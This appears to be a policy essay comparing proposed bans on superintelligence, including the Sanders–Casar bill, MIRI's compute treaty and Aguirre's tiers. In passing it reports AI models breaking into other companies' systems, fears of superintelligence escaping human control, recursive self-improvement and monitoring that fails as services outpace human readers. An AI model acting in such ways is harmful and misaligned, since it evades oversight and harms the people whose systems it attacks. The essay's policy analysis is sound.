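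Reason is a libertarian magazine and generally hostile to new regulation, but its main criticism is based on what the sponsors said. In announcing the introduced bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both capabilities are on the list, so by their account the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. The sponsors might accept that result. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could bring a model back once they were removed. Voters who hear about a ban on superintelligence may not realise that it could cover a product they already have.

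Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This would avoid the problem of measuring breadth, because it would ban the activity for both narrow and general systems. The new bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once without defining.

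### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the demand in a draft bill the following March.

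The Statement's preamble welcomed AI tools and described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban based on that definition would leave the hypothetical model in the table legal in every column. It would also allow artificial general intelligence, which the institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes as roughly equal to a human across many fields. The Sanders bill, as summarized in September, would ban artificial general intelligence too, because it covers systems that only match humans.

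A high threshold spares narrow AI and nearly all general AI, but it is hard to enforce in time, because the simplest way to prove that a system outperforms everyone at everything would be to build and test it. Preventing its development requires forbidding some earlier step, and every earlier step also leads to useful things. Sanders has tried to do this through the precursor list and the March draft. The draft would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. That moratorium would treat narrow and general AI alike, since both can run in the same data centres.

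### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, offered a more detailed test in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without step-by-step direction), generality (doing many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A system with all three could replace people instead of assisting them, and could be hard to control. Aguirre's proposed rules would get stricter with each property a system has.

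| Strong in | Possible example | Aguirre's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spam filter | No special rules |
| One | AlphaFold (intelligence) | Rules that depend on risk and use |
| Two | Chatbot that only answers questions (generality and intelligence) | Registration, a safety case and outside audits |
| Three | Agent that runs a research project alone | The same, plus approval of safety plans in advance |
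| Three, with very large compute | A much larger version of that agent | Ban until countries agree to lift it |

"Very large" means more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second in use, roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Aguirre would also make developers pay for harm caused by systems with all three properties, even if the developers weren't careless, and would exempt systems that clearly lack one of the properties.

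This is one of the few proposals that openly set a looser standard for narrow AI and give a reason for it. It also sets lighter rules for general systems that can't act by themselves. A driverless car has autonomy and skill but little generality, so it would count as strong in two properties, which seems about right.

The proposal's weak point is autonomy, because a customer can add it after the sale. A short program turns a chatbot into an agent by feeding the chatbot's answers back to it and letting it use a web browser. Companies now sell such agents to the public, and many products that had two of the properties when Aguirre wrote the essay arguably now have three. Aguirre also leaves regulators to decide how much of each property counts as "strong", and every scale of generality has the same problem of degree.

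### A treaty with exceptions by field

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably escape human control. Its leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and its researchers published a draft treaty that November. They set low limits, consistent with their view that a single failure could kill everyone.

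The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring from 10²² upwards. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since better methods would let a developer get the same capabilities with less computation. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The arithmetic explains why that number is so small. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so at 50% utilisation 16 of them would reach the prohibited level in:

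10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

The same cluster would reach the monitored level in about two weeks.

These limits apply regardless of what a model does, so the treaty adds exceptions. The body enforcing it could allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other fields that its director-general considers safe. Evo 2, the open DNA model, was more than twice the limit and would have needed an exception. The largest ESM3 model would have been just over the limit, and the small open version would have been far below even the level at which monitoring begins.

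The exceptions bring regulation by intended use back into a treaty based on compute. A carmaker could ask for permission to train a large model for driving. If it trained a general model first and specialised it afterwards, an exception for driving would permit the kind of training run that the treaty is meant to prevent. Inspectors would have to examine the training data and test the model's other abilities before allowing the run to finish. That is feasible under a treaty this intrusive, but it requires inspectors to judge how general a model is as well as measure the compute used to train it.

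| Proposal | Compute limit for training | Consequence above it | Treatment of narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | None | None | Welcomes AI tools |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10²⁵ | Pause, then a federal charter | No exemption in the summary |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban | Lighter rules below the limit |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban | Exceptions for listed fields |

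The limits differ by a factor of a thousand because their authors disagree about how soon to expect danger. No experiment has shown which of them is right.

Legislators could instead write the exclusion into the definition. Another Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that could match or outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and distinguishes it from narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains". A credit scorer clearly fits this exclusion. But the word "designed" makes the exclusion depend on what the developer meant to build, so a railway could say that its fine-tuned language model was designed for ticketing.

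### The case for building narrow systems

Bengio told Canada's parliament that requiring more oversight of general AI would encourage developers to make specialised systems, and that business, science and medicine mostly need systems for one particular kind of question (testimony published by openparliament.ca). On this view, a looser standard for narrow AI is useful even if narrow systems aren't perfectly safe, because it steers investment away from systems whose harms are harder to predict.

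For this to work, specialised products must face lighter rules than general ones. Present law often does the reverse, which gives companies an incentive to build the general product. The EU's AI Act regulates a system that ranks job applicants more strictly than an ordinary general-purpose model, and American device law regulates an eye-screening program more strictly than a chatbot.

Bengio also told the committee that a language model becomes "much more innocuous" when a developer specialises it by limiting its knowledge to some specific questions. That would be true if the model had lost its other knowledge, but ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves that knowledge in place. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning also made some models behave worse on unrelated subjects.

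Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing an AI meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. He therefore has a stake in the idea that safer designs deserve support, although LawZero aims to make AI safer more by removing its autonomy than by narrowing its range of abilities.

In the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued for specialised systems that outperform people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, while staying within limits that people set. He argued that this approach would give humanity most of the promised benefits without creating an unbounded, autonomous system.

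Suleyman's main evidence was a Microsoft diagnostic system. Researchers gave it 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it could ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Its best version was right about 85% of the time, while 21 practising doctors averaged about 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, which made the comparison unusually hard on them. The gap is still large enough to suggest that superhuman diagnosis is a realistic goal.

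The system is less helpful as an example of narrow AI, because it was a narrow product built on a general language model. The model played a panel of doctors, with one proposing diagnoses, another choosing tests and another looking for mistakes. The system did best with o3, a general model from OpenAI. This superhuman medical system would not have existed if nobody had trained a general model.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells a general assistant, Copilot, and owns a large share of OpenAI. Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team in the same essay, soon after a revised agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue general AI independently. Promising superintelligence within limits lets a company reassure the public while competing to build it. Suleyman may well be sincere, but a regulator would want the limits in writing.

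### General systems may be cheaper and better

If general systems do the same work at lower cost, a policy that favours narrow ones has a price. Suppose it costs $300 million to develop a general model and another $50,000 to adapt it to each task, while a separate narrow model for each task costs $1 million. The two approaches cost the same when:

$300 million + $50,000 × n = $1 million × n

n ≈ 316 tasks

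A hospital that wants one tool should build the narrow one, but an economy with thousands of tasks would save a lot of money with the general model. These figures are invented, and the general model's real advantage could be greater, because for many tasks nobody has enough examples to train a narrow model.

General models can also overtake specialised ones at their own work. In mathematics, insisting on narrow AI would have meant backing the slower approach. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems that did only mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. According to Bello, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 that an internal frontier model had produced.

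Supporters of a ban can answer that the calculation leaves out the risk to everyone else, since a developer saves money by building one general system but doesn't bear all the harm if it escapes control. They can also point out that most of the savings are already available, because the Statement would leave today's general models legal and MIRI's treaty mainly limits new training. A ban would give up whatever future general models would have added. That loss would be enormous if it included cures that narrow systems would find much later or never. The underlying disagreement is therefore about how likely catastrophe is and how much specialised tools can do.

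### Combining narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute argued that a collection of AI services could provide general capability without a single general machine. Developers could automate one task after another, including the task of developing new services, until the services together could do anything people wanted. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services" and considered it safer than building one agent with its own long-term goals.

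Combining narrow systems creates a loophole in a ban on superintelligence. Suppose ten companies each sell a narrow, legal service that outperforms people at one thing, such as writing software, planning experiments or negotiating contracts. A customer could connect these services into a system that outperforms people in most domains, even though no company had built a superintelligence. AI agents already work partly this way, by calling on specialist tools such as protein-design models.

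A law could deal with this by judging the assembled system instead of its parts. The September summary of the Sanders bill would help, because it covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to reach human performance, and connecting ten services may be easy. But then whether each supplier's service is legal would depend on what the other nine sell. Regulating the coordinator seems fairer. In today's agents, it is usually a general language model that decides which tool to use, so the rules for general models can cover it.

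Drexler would add that separate services are easier to supervise than one large model, because people can inspect the messages between them and switch off a single service. This is a good reply while people still read those messages, but it becomes weaker as the services get faster and exchange more than anyone can check.

### Narrow systems for hacking and AI research

A system can be dangerous without being general. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they cited recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Those models were general, but a program that could only find and exploit software flaws could shut down hospitals if misused, even though it would rate near the bottom of any scale of generality. Biological design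 models can also be dangerous without being general.

AI research is a special case because a narrow system could produce a general one. A program that only improves training methods is as specialised as a chess engine, yet a developer could use it to reach superintelligence sooner. In 2025, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini, had sped up one part of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. That wouldn't count as "greatly" accelerating research. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research. A court might well decide that this does count as "greatly" accelerating research.

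Supporters of a ban can reply that this is why the Sanders bill lists dangerous traits separately from superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act, one of the frontier bills before Congress, could also let a regulator stop fully automated AI research. Both bills would apply inside companies, which matters because Bengio and co-authors warn that developers will use such systems internally first, where outsiders can't see them.

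A list of dangerous traits has its own drawbacks. A program that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a hospital's security staff, who can then repair them. An outright ban would protect the hospital only from attackers who obeyed it. Licensing the program for defenders would make more sense, but then the rule would depend on who uses the tool and why, as use-based regulation does.

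The exact wording of such a list can also go out of date. According to Bello, Anthropic once promised stronger precautions for any model that could "significantly help" certain groups make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company conceded that a new model met this threshold on "a very literal reading", though it thought the model didn't pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold the next month. If the wording were in a criminal statute, only Congress could change it, and Congress rarely acts that quickly.

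### When every AI is super intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed an executive order that used "super intelligence" in a different sense. In the definition Bello quotes, "Super Intelligence" and "SI" mean the systems "encompassed by the term ‘artificial intelligence’". The order nonetheless describes frontier systems as doing much more than imitating parts of human intelligence. Earlier that month, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

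Under the order, a bank's credit-scoring model, AlphaFold and the railway's chatbot are all super intelligence. The American government has pressed other countries to adopt the new name, and on 17 October the steering committee of the International Monetary Fund referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" instead.

The order doesn't change what the Sanders bill would ban, because a statute can define its own terms, but it does make the bill harder to discuss. Someone who learned the word "superintelligence" from the White House could reasonably think a ban on it would include spam filters. Bello objects that if every AI system is already superintelligence, governments can't use the word to mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks.
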